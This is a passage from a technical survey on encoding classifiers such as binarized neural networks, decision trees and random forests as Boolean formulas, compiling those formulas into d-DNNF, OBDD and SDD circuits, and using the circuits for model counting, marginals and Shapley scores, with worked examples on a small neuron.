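Baluta and colleagues formulate the condition that an encoding for counting has to meet. Let φ be the original condition and ψ its encoding, which contains all the variables of φ and possibly auxiliary ones. They call φ equicardinal to ψ if two things hold:

- Every model of φ can be extended to a model of ψ by choosing values for the auxiliary variables.
- Every model of ψ becomes a model of φ when the auxiliary variables are dropped.

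In the preprint, Baluta and colleagues called this equi-witnessability. The definition doesn't limit the number of models per input, so the economical encoding of the neuron satisfies it even though one input has three models. The definition does guarantee the projected count, which is the number of different assignments to the variables of φ that occur in models of ψ. The encoding's seven models contain four different inputs, so the projected count is 4.

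An analyst can therefore get a correct result in two ways. One is to use a counter that supports projection and tell it which variables are inputs. Baluta and colleagues do this because their encoding of cardinality constraints leaves some auxiliary variables free. The other is to define every auxiliary variable by a full equivalence, as in the ten-clause version of the neuron. Each input then has exactly one model, so any weighted model counter will work. The Tseitin transformation, the standard way to turn a circuit into CNF, does this with one new variable per gate. *Pruning Boolean d-DNNF Circuits Through Tseitin-Awareness* (2024) explains that models of the circuit and of the resulting CNF match one to one, and that the number of clauses grows linearly with the size of the circuit.

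Projection also requires care. *Projected Model Counting* (2015) gives an example in which deleting the unwanted variables from a compiled circuit and then counting as usual yields 3 instead of the correct 2, because two branches of the circuit overlap after the deletion.

Projection also cannot fix an encoding that fails the second condition. Suppose a hidden neuron h is true exactly when A and B are both true, and the classifier outputs 1 when h is false, so three of the four inputs produce a 1. If the encoding contains only "h implies A" and "h implies B", h may also be false when A and B are both true, and the projected count is 4 instead of 3. Neurons in a trained network usually feed into later neurons through both positive and negative weights, so the clauses for hidden neurons must enforce both directions of the equivalence.

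Baluta and colleagues prove that equicardinal encodings can be joined with an AND if they share no auxiliary variables. A program can therefore encode a large network neuron by neuron and add the query at the end. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) instead describes each neuron as a hardware module, connects the modules to one for the property, and uses standard circuit-design tools to translate the result into a CNF. The CNF is meant for a SAT solver, so anyone who wants to count its models should first check that the translation preserves their number.

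### Clauses, pseudo-Boolean constraints and native constraints

The size of the formula depends heavily on its format. A pseudo-Boolean constraint is a linear inequality over literals with whole-number coefficients, where a true literal counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Two of them describe the neuron without any auxiliary variables:

- A + B + ¬C + 2¬v ≥ 2
- ¬A + ¬B + C + 2v ≥ 2

If v is true, the term 2¬v is 0, and the first constraint requires at least two of A, B and ¬C to be true. If v is false, the second constraint requires at least two of ¬A, ¬B and C to be true. In each case the other constraint holds automatically.

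Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) store a neuron as a single constraint, which lists its literals, its threshold and its output variable. For the neuron with A, B, C and v numbered 1 to 4, the line in the input file is "b 1 2 -3 0 2 4 0". The solver applies the counting rule directly. For example, if v is true and one of the three literals is false, it sets the other two to true.

The table compares the formats for a neuron with n inputs and threshold k, first in general and then for n = 784 (a 28 by 28 black-and-white image) and k = 392.

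| Format | Size per neuron | 784 inputs, k = 392 |
|---|---|---|
| CNF without auxiliary variables | exponential in n | more than 10^234 clauses |
| CNF with a sequential counter | about n × k variables | about 307,000 variables and 1.2 million clauses |
| CNF with a cardinality network | order n log² k | tens of thousands |
| CNF with adders | order n | about 1,600 variables and 11,000 clauses |
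| Pseudo-Boolean | 2 constraints | 2 constraints |
| Native | 1 constraint | 1 constraint |

A cardinality network, which Baluta and colleagues use, sorts the literals so that the true ones come first, then checks position k. Adders instead count the true literals in binary. Each full adder sums three bits using two auxiliary variables and 14 clauses, and adding n literals takes fewer than n full adders. Even with this compact encoding, 200 neurons with 784 inputs each need about 2.2 million clauses. Yang and colleagues also find that the CNF has order n variables and clauses per neuron, and report that formulas for networks with a few hundred neurons easily reach millions of both.

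CNF remains common because most tools accept nothing else. Lai, Xu and Yin (2023), in *PBCounter*, note that the weighted model counters of the time all worked on CNF, and built one that takes pseudo-Boolean constraints directly. They argue that translation to CNF adds many auxiliary variables and can damage the structure of the original constraints. Hidden neurons still need their own variables in the two compact formats, but each variable is equivalent to a condition on the previous layer, so the inputs determine its value and the count stays correct.

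### Decision trees and forests

A decision tree is easy to write in CNF. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (2020) describes a class as an OR over the paths that lead to it, each path being an AND of the decisions along it. To get clauses instead, the encoder can forbid the paths that lead to the other class. Suppose a tree tests C first, then A, then B if necessary, and computes the same function as the neuron. Three of its paths end in 0: C, A and B all false; C true and A false; C and A true and B false. Negating each path gives

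(C ∨ A ∨ B) ∧ (¬C ∨ A) ∧ (¬C ∨ ¬A ∨ B),

with one clause per path and no auxiliary variables.

Numerical features can be encoded exactly because a tree only compares them with fixed thresholds. If the tree asks whether age is at least 30 and whether it is at least 50, two Boolean variables record the answers. The formula must then include the clause "at least 50 implies at least 30". Without such clauses, the count includes impossible cases, such as a person who is at least 50 but under 30. A feature with 20 intervals has 19 threshold variables and 524,288 assignments to them, of which only 20 correspond to an actual value. The chain of coin flips from the previous section can supply the weights.

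A random forest combines the votes of many trees. *ASTERYX* (2022) gives each tree a variable that is equivalent to the tree's formula and adds a cardinality constraint over these variables. The forest then has the same form as a binarized neuron whose inputs are the tree variables, so the counter circuits above apply unchanged.

Ji and Darwiche avoid auxiliary variables by building a circuit. They feed the trees' formulas into a sorting network, in which each comparator takes two formulas α and β and returns α ∨ β and α ∧ β, the larger and the smaller of their truth values. After sorting, output k is true exactly when at least k trees vote for the class. For three trees, they pad the list with "false" to get four entries and take the second output. The result's only variables are the features, but it is a circuit with shared gates, so a counter that accepts only CNF would still need the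 Tseitin variables.

With more than two classes, ties become a practical concern. Ji and Darwiche give the example of five trees whose votes split 2, 2 and 1. Under their definition, the input belongs to both leading classes, so the class probabilities can add up to more than 1. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023), which encodes forests for model counting, breaks ties using a fixed ranking of the classes. Some forest programs average the trees' class probabilities instead of counting votes, so a majority formula doesn't describe them.

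Counting models is also much harder for a random forest than for a single tree. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves that any CNF can be converted into an equivalent random forest in linear time. One simple construction turns each of the m clauses into a small tree and adds m − 1 trees that always vote 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m votes, and the forest reaches it only when every clause is true. This gives the forest the same models as the CNF, so exact model counting on forests is #P-hard.

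### Linear classifiers and weights with several bits

A linear classifier with Boolean inputs is a pseudo-Boolean constraint once its coefficients are whole numbers. For the original neuron, multiplying 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52 by 100 gives 115A + 95B − 105C ≥ 52. Replacing −105C with 105¬C − 105 makes all coefficients positive and gives 115A + 95B + 105¬C ≥ 157. Both steps are exact. A CNF encoding of such a constraint needs adders, sorting networks or decision diagrams that can handle coefficients other than 1.

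Naive Bayes classifiers with Boolean features reduce to the same form. The odds of class 1 are its prior odds multiplied by one factor per feature, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Suppose the classes are equally common. Feature S multiplies the odds by 4 when present and by 1/4 when absent, and features U and V each do the same with 2 and 1/2. The classifier answers "yes" at a probability of 80% or more, which means odds of at least 4. In base-2 logarithms, S contributes ±2, U and V contribute ±1 each, and the sum must reach 2. This is equivalent to

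2S + U + V ≥ 3,

so the answer is "yes" when S and at least one of U and V are present.

The logarithms are whole numbers here only because the factors are powers of two. In general they are irrational, and the encoder has to keep enough digits that no input ends up on the wrong side of the threshold. Rounding is a particular problem for inputs exactly on the threshold. With S and U present and V absent, for example, the odds are exactly the threshold value of 4, and a program that adds rounded natural logarithms might classify the input either way. If the question is about that program, the formula should include its rounding.

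Encoding a network whose weights have several bits requires arithmetic on binary numbers. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) multiplies floating-point weights by 2^f, for a chosen precision f, and drops the fractional part. It then writes the network as a bit-vector formula, whose variables are binary numbers of fixed length, with enough bits to prevent overflow. Shifts and additions replace multiplications by constants. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that checking a given assignment against a bit-vector formula takes polynomial time, so counting the inputs that such a network accepts is in #P.

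Dropping decimals can change the computed probability greatly or not at all. For the neuron with coefficients 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and threshold 0.52, f = 1 gives 2A + B − 2C ≥ 1, which is the same function. With f = 0 the condition becomes A − C ≥ 0, so the neuron also fires when all inputs are 0, and the probability of output 1 rises from 0.202 to 0.730. Each probability is exact for its rounded neuron. If the device runs the whole-number version, the analyst should encode that version. If it runs the floating-point version, the analyst must either show that rounding changed no decision or encode floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, which is possible in principle but produces far larger formulas.

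The same issue can arise in the first layer of a binarized network. A greyscale pixel is an eight-bit number, and its highest bit counts 128 times as much as its lowest. First-layer neurons then need pseudo-Boolean constraints with unequal coefficients, even though all the network's weights are +1 or −1.

### Networks built from logic gates

Some recent networks are built from logic gates. Each node of a logic gate network takes two bits and applies one of the 16 possible two-input gates, such as AND or XOR. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) summarizes how these networks are trained. Gates have no gradients, so during training each node computes a mixture of continuous versions of all 16 gates, such as a product in place of AND. After training, each node keeps only its most probable gate. This changes the function, but it happens before deployment, so a formula for the final gates exactly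 represents the deployed classifier.

Each gate needs one variable and at most four clauses, one for each combination of its two input values. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, trained networks with three layers of up to 300 gates on five tabular datasets. The largest have 900 gates, so they need at most 3,600 clauses before the output stage, about a third as many as an adder encoding of a single binarized neuron with 784 inputs. These are small networks for tabular data, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about image classifiers of equal accuracy.

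The output stage needs cardinality constraints again. Each class has a block of output bits, and its score is the number of true bits in the block. Kresse and colleagues sort every block with a sorting network to compare scores position by position. They encode the networks for a SAT solver, which searches for pairs of similar inputs that receive different labels. Two details would need attention before anyone used their formula for model counting.

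The encoding makes the variable w_c, for "class c wins", imply that c has the winning score, but omits the converse. So w_c can be false on inputs where c wins, and a correct count needs the full equivalence. The encoding also gives ties to the class with the higher number, while common library routines for finding the largest score return the first of the tied classes. Scores are small whole numbers, so ties may be frequent, and the encoding has to use the deployed program's tie-breaking rule.

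### From formulas back to networks

Formulas can also be translated into networks. Baluta and colleagues prove that exact counting on BNNs is #P-hard by turning an arbitrary CNF into a network with two layers of neurons. Each clause becomes a neuron connected only to its variables, with weight +1 for a positive literal and −1 for a negated one. A final neuron checks that all clause neurons output +1.

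A clause with m literals gives a weighted sum of −m if all its literals are false and at least −m + 2 otherwise. A bias of m − 1 therefore makes the neuron fire exactly when the clause is true. (The proof as printed uses the bias m. With the paper's own rule that a neuron fires at a sum of 0, such a neuron would always fire, but the correction leaves the theorem intact.) The final neuron adds up the outputs of the n clause neurons and has bias −n, so it fires only if all of them output +1. For the three-clause formula of the small neuron, the network is:

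- q1 fires when x_A + x_B + 1 ≥ 0
- q2 fires when x_A − x_C + 1 ≥ 0
- q3 fires when x_B − x_C + 1 ≥ 0
- the output fires when q1 + q2 + q3 − 3 ≥ 0

It outputs +1 on the same four inputs as before. In general, the network has one input per variable and outputs +1 exactly on the formula's models, so the two counts are equal. A variable that occurs in several clauses must feed all of them from the same input, because separate copies could take different values and change the count. Approximating the network's count is therefore at least as hard as approximating the formula's. Baluta and colleagues note that an efficient randomized algorithm with (ε, δ) guarantees would imply NP = RP, meaning that randomized algorithms could solve every NP problem efficiently, which most complexity theorists doubt.

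*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) uses similar building blocks to prove that deciding whether a two-class BNN outputs 1 for at least one input is NP-complete.

Counting accepted inputs is easy for a single binarized neuron but hard for a network, because two layers of such neurons can express any CNF. For a single neuron with weights +1 and −1, the number of accepted inputs is a sum of binomial coefficients, 3 + 1 = 4 in the example. If the inputs are independent, replacing truth values with probabilities in the sequential counter's recursion gives the exact probability of acceptance in about n × k steps. But if the coefficients are arbitrary, counting is #P-complete even for a single neuron, as noted in an earlier section.

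## Compiling a formula into a circuit and reading off probabilities

Knowledge compilation rewrites the encoded formula as a circuit of AND and OR gates, structured so that multiplication and addition give the weighted count. Compilation may be slow or may fail, but each formula only has to be compiled once.

### Three properties that make counting easy

A circuit is in negation normal form (NNF) if it consists of AND gates, OR gates and literals, so negation occurs only at the inputs. Shi and colleagues note that converting any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates to this form at most doubles its size. One gate can feed several others, so a circuit may be much smaller than the same formula written out in full.

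NNF alone doesn't make counting easier, since every CNF is already an NNF circuit. Darwiche and Marquis (2011), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, which first appeared in 2002, compare more than a dozen restricted kinds of NNF. Three restrictions matter for counting:

- Decomposability: the inputs of an AND gate share no variables.
- Determinism: no assignment makes two inputs of the same OR gate true.
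- Smoothness: all inputs of an OR gate mention the same variables.

A d-DNNF is an NNF circuit that is decomposable and deterministic. A DNNF only has to be decomposable.

In a decomposable circuit, the subcircuits feeding each AND gate share no variables, so if the inputs are independent, the probability that all the subcircuits are true is the product of their probabilities. The neuron's CNF, (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (B ∨ ¬C), is not decomposable because each variable occurs in two clauses. Multiplying the clause probabilities, 0.28, 0.73 and 0.76, gives 0.155 instead of the correct 0.202. The neuron's other form, [¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B], is decomposable.

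The probabilities of an OR gate's inputs can be added if the gate is deterministic, meaning that no two of its inputs can be true at once. The outer OR is deterministic because one side requires C to be false and the other requires it to be true. The inner OR, A ∨ B, is not deterministic because A and B can both be true. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 at the inner OR gives 0.3, and the whole circuit then returns 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.216, which counts the input A=1, B=1, C=0 twice. Rewriting the inner OR as A ∨ (¬A ∧ B) removes the overlap. Its probability is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the total is 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.006 = 0.202.

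Smoothness makes correction factors unnecessary. For a plain model count, every literal has weight 1, so A ∨ (¬A ∧ B) gives 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, although the equivalent formula A ∨ B has three models. The branch A doesn't contain B, so it covers two models. Multiplying that branch by a correction factor of 2 gives the right count, 2 + 1 = 3. Replacing it with A ∧ (B ∨ ¬B) makes the circuit smooth and gives the same count without the factor.

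This problem does not affect the result when the weights are probabilities, because the weights of B and ¬B add up to 1. The result becomes wrong when the analyst enters the observation B=1 by setting the weight of ¬B to zero. The circuit without smoothing still returns 0.202, while the smooth circuit returns 0.7 × (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2) + 0.006 = 0.146, the correct probability that B is true and the neuron fires.

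Darwiche and Marquis find that decomposability alone is enough to check quickly whether a circuit has a model and to list its models. Fast counting also requires determinism. They also find that determinism and smoothness make none of the queries they study tractable without decomposability. An algorithm can smooth any circuit in polynomial time without destroying decomposability or determinism.

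Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A canonical generalization of OBDD* that deciding whether a given OR gate in a DNNF is deterministic is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a formula has no models. Compilers therefore build circuits whose OR gates are deterministic by construction.

### OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) tests one variable at a time, in the same order on every path. A test of X becomes the circuit (X ∧ α) ∨ (¬X ∧ β), where α and β are later tests or constants. The OR gate is deterministic because X cannot be both true and false, and the AND gates are decomposable because no path tests X twice.

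With the order C, A, B, the neuron needs four tests. The test of B returns 1 with probability 0.2. When C is false, the test of A gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and when C is true, another test of A gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The test of C then gives 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.202. Both tests of A lead to the same test of B, so the diagram stores that test once.

A sentential decision diagram (SDD) can branch on several variables at once. It follows a vtree, the binary tree that fixes how the AND gates split the variables. Each branching step lists conditions on the variables to the left, exactly one of which holds for any assignment, and attaches a function of the variables to the right. With A and B on the left and C on the right, the neuron becomes:

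| Condition on A and B | Probability | Remaining function |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.02 | 1 |
| Exactly one true | 0.26 | ¬C |
| Neither true | 0.72 | 0 |

The weighted count is 0.02 + 0.26 × 0.7 = 0.202. An OBDD is an SDD that always has a single variable on the left.

A structured d-DNNF also follows a vtree, but its branches only have to be mutually exclusive. They don't have to cover every case, and the variables that make them exclusive can be on either side of a vtree split. A general d-DNNF has no vtree, so different branches can split the variables differently.

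Capelli and colleagues add a new language, the tree decision diagram (TDD). At each node of the vtree, a TDD groups the assignments to the variables below that node by the function they leave for the remaining variables. For the neuron, with A and B under one node, the TDD keeps the groups in the first two rows of the table and drops the third group, which can never lead to output 1.

All five languages allow counting in polynomial time, but only some also allow combining finished circuits in polynomial time. The table's entries for every language except d-DNNF are for circuits that share a variable order or vtree.

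| Language | AND of two circuits | OR of two circuits | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBDD | yes | yes | yes |
| TDD | yes | yes | yes |
| SDD | yes | yes | yes |
| Structured d-DNNF | yes | no | no |
| d-DNNF | no, unless P = NP | no, unless P = NP | left open by Darwiche and Marquis |

An analyst doesn't need negation to find the probability of output 0, which is 1 minus the probability of output 1. Comparing two classifiers f and g seems to require it, because "f and g disagree" means (f ∧ ¬g) ∨ (¬f ∧ g). But

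P(f ≠ g) = P(f) + P(g) − 2P(f ∧ g),

so an AND and three counts are enough. For the neuron and A ∨ B, this gives 0.202 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.202 = 0.078, as in the table of queries. Structured d-DNNFs can therefore handle the comparison, while for general d-DNNFs the analyst would have to compile f ∧ g separately. For SDDs with a common vtree, *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) notes that a polynomial-time test decides whether one implies the other. For two classifiers, this means checking whether one accepts every input that the other accepts.

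### How much smaller the less restricted circuits can be

One language is at least as succinct as another if every circuit in the second has an equivalent in the first that is at most polynomially larger. This compares the smallest circuits that exist, regardless of how long they take to find.

*SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (Bova, 2016) proves that some functions have SDDs exponentially smaller than any of their OBDDs. One is the hidden weighted bit function, which counts how many of its n inputs are 1 and outputs the input at that position. An SDD of size proportional to n³ computes it, but every OBDD for it has exponential size.

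Structured d-DNNFs can be smaller still. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (Vinall-Smeeth, 2024) constructs functions that have a structured d-DNNF of size n but for which every SDD has size at least about n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The negations of these functions have no small structured DNNF. The functions therefore have no small SDD, because negating one would give a small circuit of that kind for the negation. General d-DNNFs can be exponentially smaller than structured ones.

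TDDs fall between OBDDs and SDDs. Capelli and colleagues show that some formulas have polynomial-size TDDs but no polynomial-size OBDDs, and that every TDD has an equivalent SDD of at most about the square of its size. The hidden weighted bit function needs a TDD of exponential size. The advantage of TDDs is that the smallest one for a given vtree is unique and an efficient algorithm can find it. SDDs also have a standard form, but it can be exponentially larger than the smallest equivalent SDD, and combining two SDDs in standard form can cause a similar increase in size. TDDs may therefore become a good target for compilers that combine many small circuits. This advantage is only theoretical so far, since Capelli and colleagues leave building a compiler to future work.

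In practice, compiling to d-DNNF tends to succeed more often than compiling to OBDD or SDD. *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) tested these three older languages on formulas that mix Boolean variables with conditions from other theories, such as arithmetic. Substantially more of the formulas compiled to d-DNNF than to either of the others, and they compiled in significantly less time. Encoded classifiers are a different kind of formula, so the result may not carry over to them. But the reason for it applies generally, since OBDDs and SDDs must satisfy stricter conditions, which makes them harder to build.

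For some formulas, even the least restricted of these circuits is too large. Meng, Pu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic*. They prove that if every row and column of an n by n table of Boolean variables must contain at least one true entry, every DNNF for this condition has size exponential in n. The proof uses a known procedure that turns any DNNF into a slightly larger one that keeps only the models with the fewest true entries. For this condition, those models are the tables with exactly one true entry in each row and column, and earlier work had shown that every DNNF for them is exponential in size.

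The condition is a CNF with 2n clauses, so the construction at the end of the previous section turns it into a binarized network with n² inputs and 2n + 1 neurons. No compiler can produce a small DNNF for this network, but its accepted inputs are easy to count when all inputs are equally likely. Inclusion–exclusion over the empty columns counts them with a sum of only n + 1 terms, which for a 2 by 2 table is 9 − 2 + 0 = 7.

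Some languages allow fast counting but are not a kind of d-DNNF. One example is extended affine decision trees, which can branch on whether an odd number of variables in a set are true. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025) proves that some functions with small trees of this kind have no small d-DNNF, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

### Building the circuit

Bottom-up compilers build a small circuit for each clause and combine the circuits with AND, usually one at a time. For the neuron, combining (A ∨ B) with (A ∨ ¬C) gives A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C), which has five models. Adding (B ∨ ¬C) removes the model A=1, B=0, C=1 and leaves the neuron's four models.

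Shi and colleagues give a running time of order s × t for combining two SDDs of sizes s and t. The result can also be that large, so combining ten circuits of size 10 could in the worst case produce one of size 10^10. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* identifies this growth, which is exponential in the number of factors, as a limit on exact compilation. Compilers try to shrink the circuit after each step, but an intermediate circuit can still be much larger than the final one, so the order in which the compiler adds the clauses also matters.

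The same method can start from a circuit instead of a CNF. The compiler begins with the inputs and computes an SDD for each gate from the SDDs of the gates that feed it. This avoids the auxiliary variables of a CNF encoding, but it requires a language with fast AND, OR and negation. Shi and colleagues use this approach for neural networks, which the next section covers.

Top-down compilers search for models and record the search as a circuit. For the neuron's CNF, the steps are:

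1. Branch on C. If C is false, the clauses (A ∨ ¬C) and (B ∨ ¬C) are satisfied, and A ∨ B remains.
2. If C is true, these two clauses force A and B to be true, which also satisfies the third clause. This branch becomes C ∧ A ∧ B.
3. In the branch with C false, branch on A. If A is true, nothing remains to be satisfied. If A is false, B must be true.

The recorded circuit is [¬C ∧ (A ∨ (¬A ∧ B))] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B], the d-DNNF from the start of this section. Each branching step creates an OR gate whose two inputs require opposite values of a variable, so the gate is deterministic.

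The compiler creates AND gates by splitting the formula into parts that share no variables. Suppose the formula is (A ∨ B ∨ X) ∧ (D ∨ E ∨ X) and the search sets X to false. The remaining clauses, A ∨ B and D ∨ E, have no variables in common, so the compiler handles each separately and joins the results with a decomposable AND gate. This branch has 3 × 3 = 9 models. The branch with X true has 16, so the formula has 25 models in total.

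The compiler also caches the subproblems it has solved. When one recurs, the compiler connects the new gate to the existing subcircuit. Meng and colleagues extend this idea to formulas about objects and the relations between them. Their compiler treats two subproblems as equivalent if they allow the same completions. In their experiments, it often produced smaller circuits in less time than compilers that first expanded the formula into ordinary clauses.

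A model counter can run the same kind of search and keep only the numbers, which is usually better when the analyst needs a single probability.

### Variable order and treewidth

The size of an OBDD can depend greatly on the order of its variables. A multiplexer, for example, has k address bits and 2^k data bits, and outputs the data bit whose number the address encodes. With k = 5, an OBDD that tests the address first needs 31 nodes to select the data bit and one node for each of the 32 data bits, or 63 in total. If it tests the data first, it needs a separate path for every combination of the 32 data bits until it reaches the address, which takes about 2^32 nodes, or more than four billion.

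The diagram must distinguish two partial assignments whenever they leave different functions of the remaining variables, so its width after each variable depends on the number of different functions left. For a binarized neuron, the remaining function depends only on how many literals have been true so far. After i inputs, there are therefore at most i + 1 different functions, whatever the variable order. If the diagram reads a multiplexer's data bits before its address bits, every combination of data bits leaves a different function.

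SDDs, TDDs and structured d-DNNFs depend on the vtree in a similar way. Capelli and colleagues note that finding a good vtree in practice is still an open problem for TDDs, and that the existing SDD compiler searches for one by making local changes to the tree.

Low treewidth in a formula's graph guarantees that a good vtree exists. This graph has one point per variable and an edge between two variables if they occur in the same clause. A chain of clauses such as (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (x3 ∨ x4) gives a graph of treewidth 1, and the neuron's three clauses give a triangle, which has treewidth 2. When treewidth is low, small groups of variables separate one part of the formula from the rest. If k variables form such a boundary, one part can influence the other only through the values of these variables, so at most 2^k different functions can remain.

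Capelli and colleagues use this argument to derive a bottom-up compiler that takes time 2^O(k) × mn for a CNF with n variables, m clauses and treewidth k. The time is exponential only in the treewidth. They prove a similar result for Boolean circuits, bounding the number of functions by 3^(k+2). The previous bound was doubly exponential in k.

These guarantees are too weak to be useful for densely connected networks. If every neuron in a layer of 100 takes all 784 pixels of an image as input, the treewidth of the encoded formula is at least 100, so the exponential factor in the bound is at least 2^100, or about 10^30. However, Chavira and Darwiche emphasise that this bound is only a worst case for methods that also exploit local structure, such as variables whose values follow from others. A network may also have learned a much simpler function than its connections suggest.

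### Class probabilities and marginals

The circuit does not need to be recompiled when the input distribution changes. If P(C=1) rises from 0.3 to 0.5, only the weights of C and ¬C change, and the neuron's probability of output 1 becomes 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.15.

A second pass, from the output back to the inputs, gives the marginals of all variables at once. It uses the same rules as backpropagation, the method for computing gradients when training neural networks:

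- The output gate gets the value 1.
- An OR gate passes its value on to each of its inputs unchanged.
- An AND gate gives each input its own value times the forward results of the other inputs.
- A literal or gate that receives several values adds them up.

The circuit must be smooth for this to work. The value that arrives at a literal is the derivative of the weighted count with respect to that literal's weight. When the inputs are independent, this derivative equals the probability that the neuron fires given that the literal is true. Multiplying it by the literal's weight gives the probability that the literal is true and the neuron fires. Dividing that product by 0.202, the probability that the neuron fires, gives the probability that the literal is true given that the neuron fires.

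| Literal | Derivative | Derivative × weight | Probability given output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.076 | 0.376 |
| ¬A | 0.14 | 0.126 | 0.624 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.146 | 0.723 |
| ¬B | 0.07 | 0.056 | 0.277 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| ¬C | 0.28 | 0.196 | 0.970 |

The two passes compute the answers to several earlier queries at once. For example, the last two derivatives are the rates in the demographic parity ratio, 0.02 / 0.28. Without these passes, a classifier with 784 inputs would need 784 separate counts.

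The same backward pass can also give the class probabilities. The analyst compiles the formula for the whole classifier and leaves the output variables free, with weight 1 for both literals. If the encoding gives each input exactly one model, the derivative for the output variable of class c is the probability of class c. A classifier for the ten digits then needs one forward and one backward pass instead of ten counts.

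### Missing features, examples and uncertain weights

Computing an expected prediction when features are missing takes only a forward pass through the circuit. For each observed feature, the analyst sets the weight of the matching literal to 1 and that of its negation to 0. Missing features keep their probabilities. If a record contains only A=1, the smooth circuit for the neuron returns an expected prediction of 0.76. Each feature can be 0, 1 or missing, so a classifier with n features has 3^n partial records, and the same circuit handles all of them. The calculation assumes that the features are independent.

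The circuit can also generate random inputs on which the neuron fires. Sampling starts at the output and chooses a branch at each OR gate with probability proportional to the branch's weight. The branch with C false has probability 0.196 / 0.202, or about 0.97. Within it, the branch with A true has probability 0.1 / 0.28, or about 0.36, and B then follows its own distribution. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) covers sampling in which all models are equally likely, and direct access, which finds the k-th model in a fixed order. To find the neuron's third model in the order A, B, C, the algorithm first counts the models with A=0. There is one, so it looks for the second model with A=1. One model with A=1 has B=0, so the algorithm sets B=1 and takes the first model there, which is A=1, B=1, C=0.

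The weights are often estimates from data. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda, 2026) treats the weights as random variables and computes the variance of the weighted count. Suppose the frequencies of A, B and C each come from the same 100 independent records. Their standard errors are 0.03, 0.04 and about 0.046, which give the neuron's probability of 0.202 a standard deviation of about 0.034. Most of this comes from B, whose standard error contributes 0.04 × (0.73 − 0.07) ≈ 0.026. An analyst who wants a more reliable answer should therefore collect more data on B first.

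The need to compute the variance also affects the choice of circuit language. The algorithm by Nakamura and colleagues works through pairs of gates and needs a structured d-DNNF, so that both gates in a pair split the variables in the same way. Its running time grows with the square of the circuit's size. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm computes the variance on general d-DNNFs unless P = NP, even though the weighted count can be computed in polynomial time on them. Dropping the vtree to get a smaller circuit therefore also removes the guarantee that the variance can be computed efficiently.

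### Shapley scores

A Shapley score measures how much a feature contributed to the output for one particular input. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The calculation starts with all features unknown and reveals their values one at a time in some order. Each revealed value changes the expected output, and the feature gets credit for the change. The feature's Shapley score is its average credit over all possible orders.

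Let v(S) be the expected output when the features in S have their values from the input and the others are random. For n features, the score of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that do not contain i. Take the input A=1, B=0, C=0, on which the neuron fires:

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.202 |
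| A=1 | 0.76 |
| B=0 | 0.07 |
| C=0 | 0.28 |
| A=1, B=0 | 0.70 |
| A=1, C=0 | 1 |
| B=0, C=0 | 0.10 |
| all three | 1 |

For A, the weights in the formula are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set with one other feature and 1/3 for the set with both. Its score is 0.558/3 + 0.63/6 + 0.72/6 + 0.9/3 = 0.711. The scores of B and C are −0.084 and 0.171. B's negative score is reasonable because its value of 0 makes it harder for the neuron to fire. The three scores add up to 0.798, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.202.

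The formula involves 2^n sets, more than a billion for 30 features, but with independent features a circuit can add up whole groups of sets at once. Give each literal that agrees with the input the weight z plus its probability, where z is a symbol, and leave the other literals' weights alone. The weighted count is now a polynomial in z. For the neuron it is

0.202 + 1.11z + 1.8z² + z³.

The coefficient of z is 0.76 + 0.07 + 0.28 = 1.11, the sum of v over all sets with one feature, and the coefficient of z² is the sum over all sets with two. To get the score of A, we compute this polynomial over the other features twice, once with A fixed to 1 and once with A random. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.558 + 1.35z + 0.9z², and weighting these coefficients by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 gives 0.711 again. The gates now add and multiply polynomials of degree at most n instead of numbers, so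 the computation takes time polynomial in n and the size of the circuit.

Two papers presented in 2021 established when Shapley scores can be computed efficiently. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* proves that, with independent features, computing the scores is equivalent to computing the model's expected output, up to polynomial factors. One direction holds because the scores add up to the output minus its average, so a fast method for computing the scores also gives the average quickly. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations for Classification over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for circuits that are both deterministic and decomposable, and shows that the problem becomes #P-hard if either property is missing. The results therefore cover OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs, but they don't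 make the scores easy to compute for a neural network that nobody has managed to compile into such a circuit.

### When compilation is worth the cost

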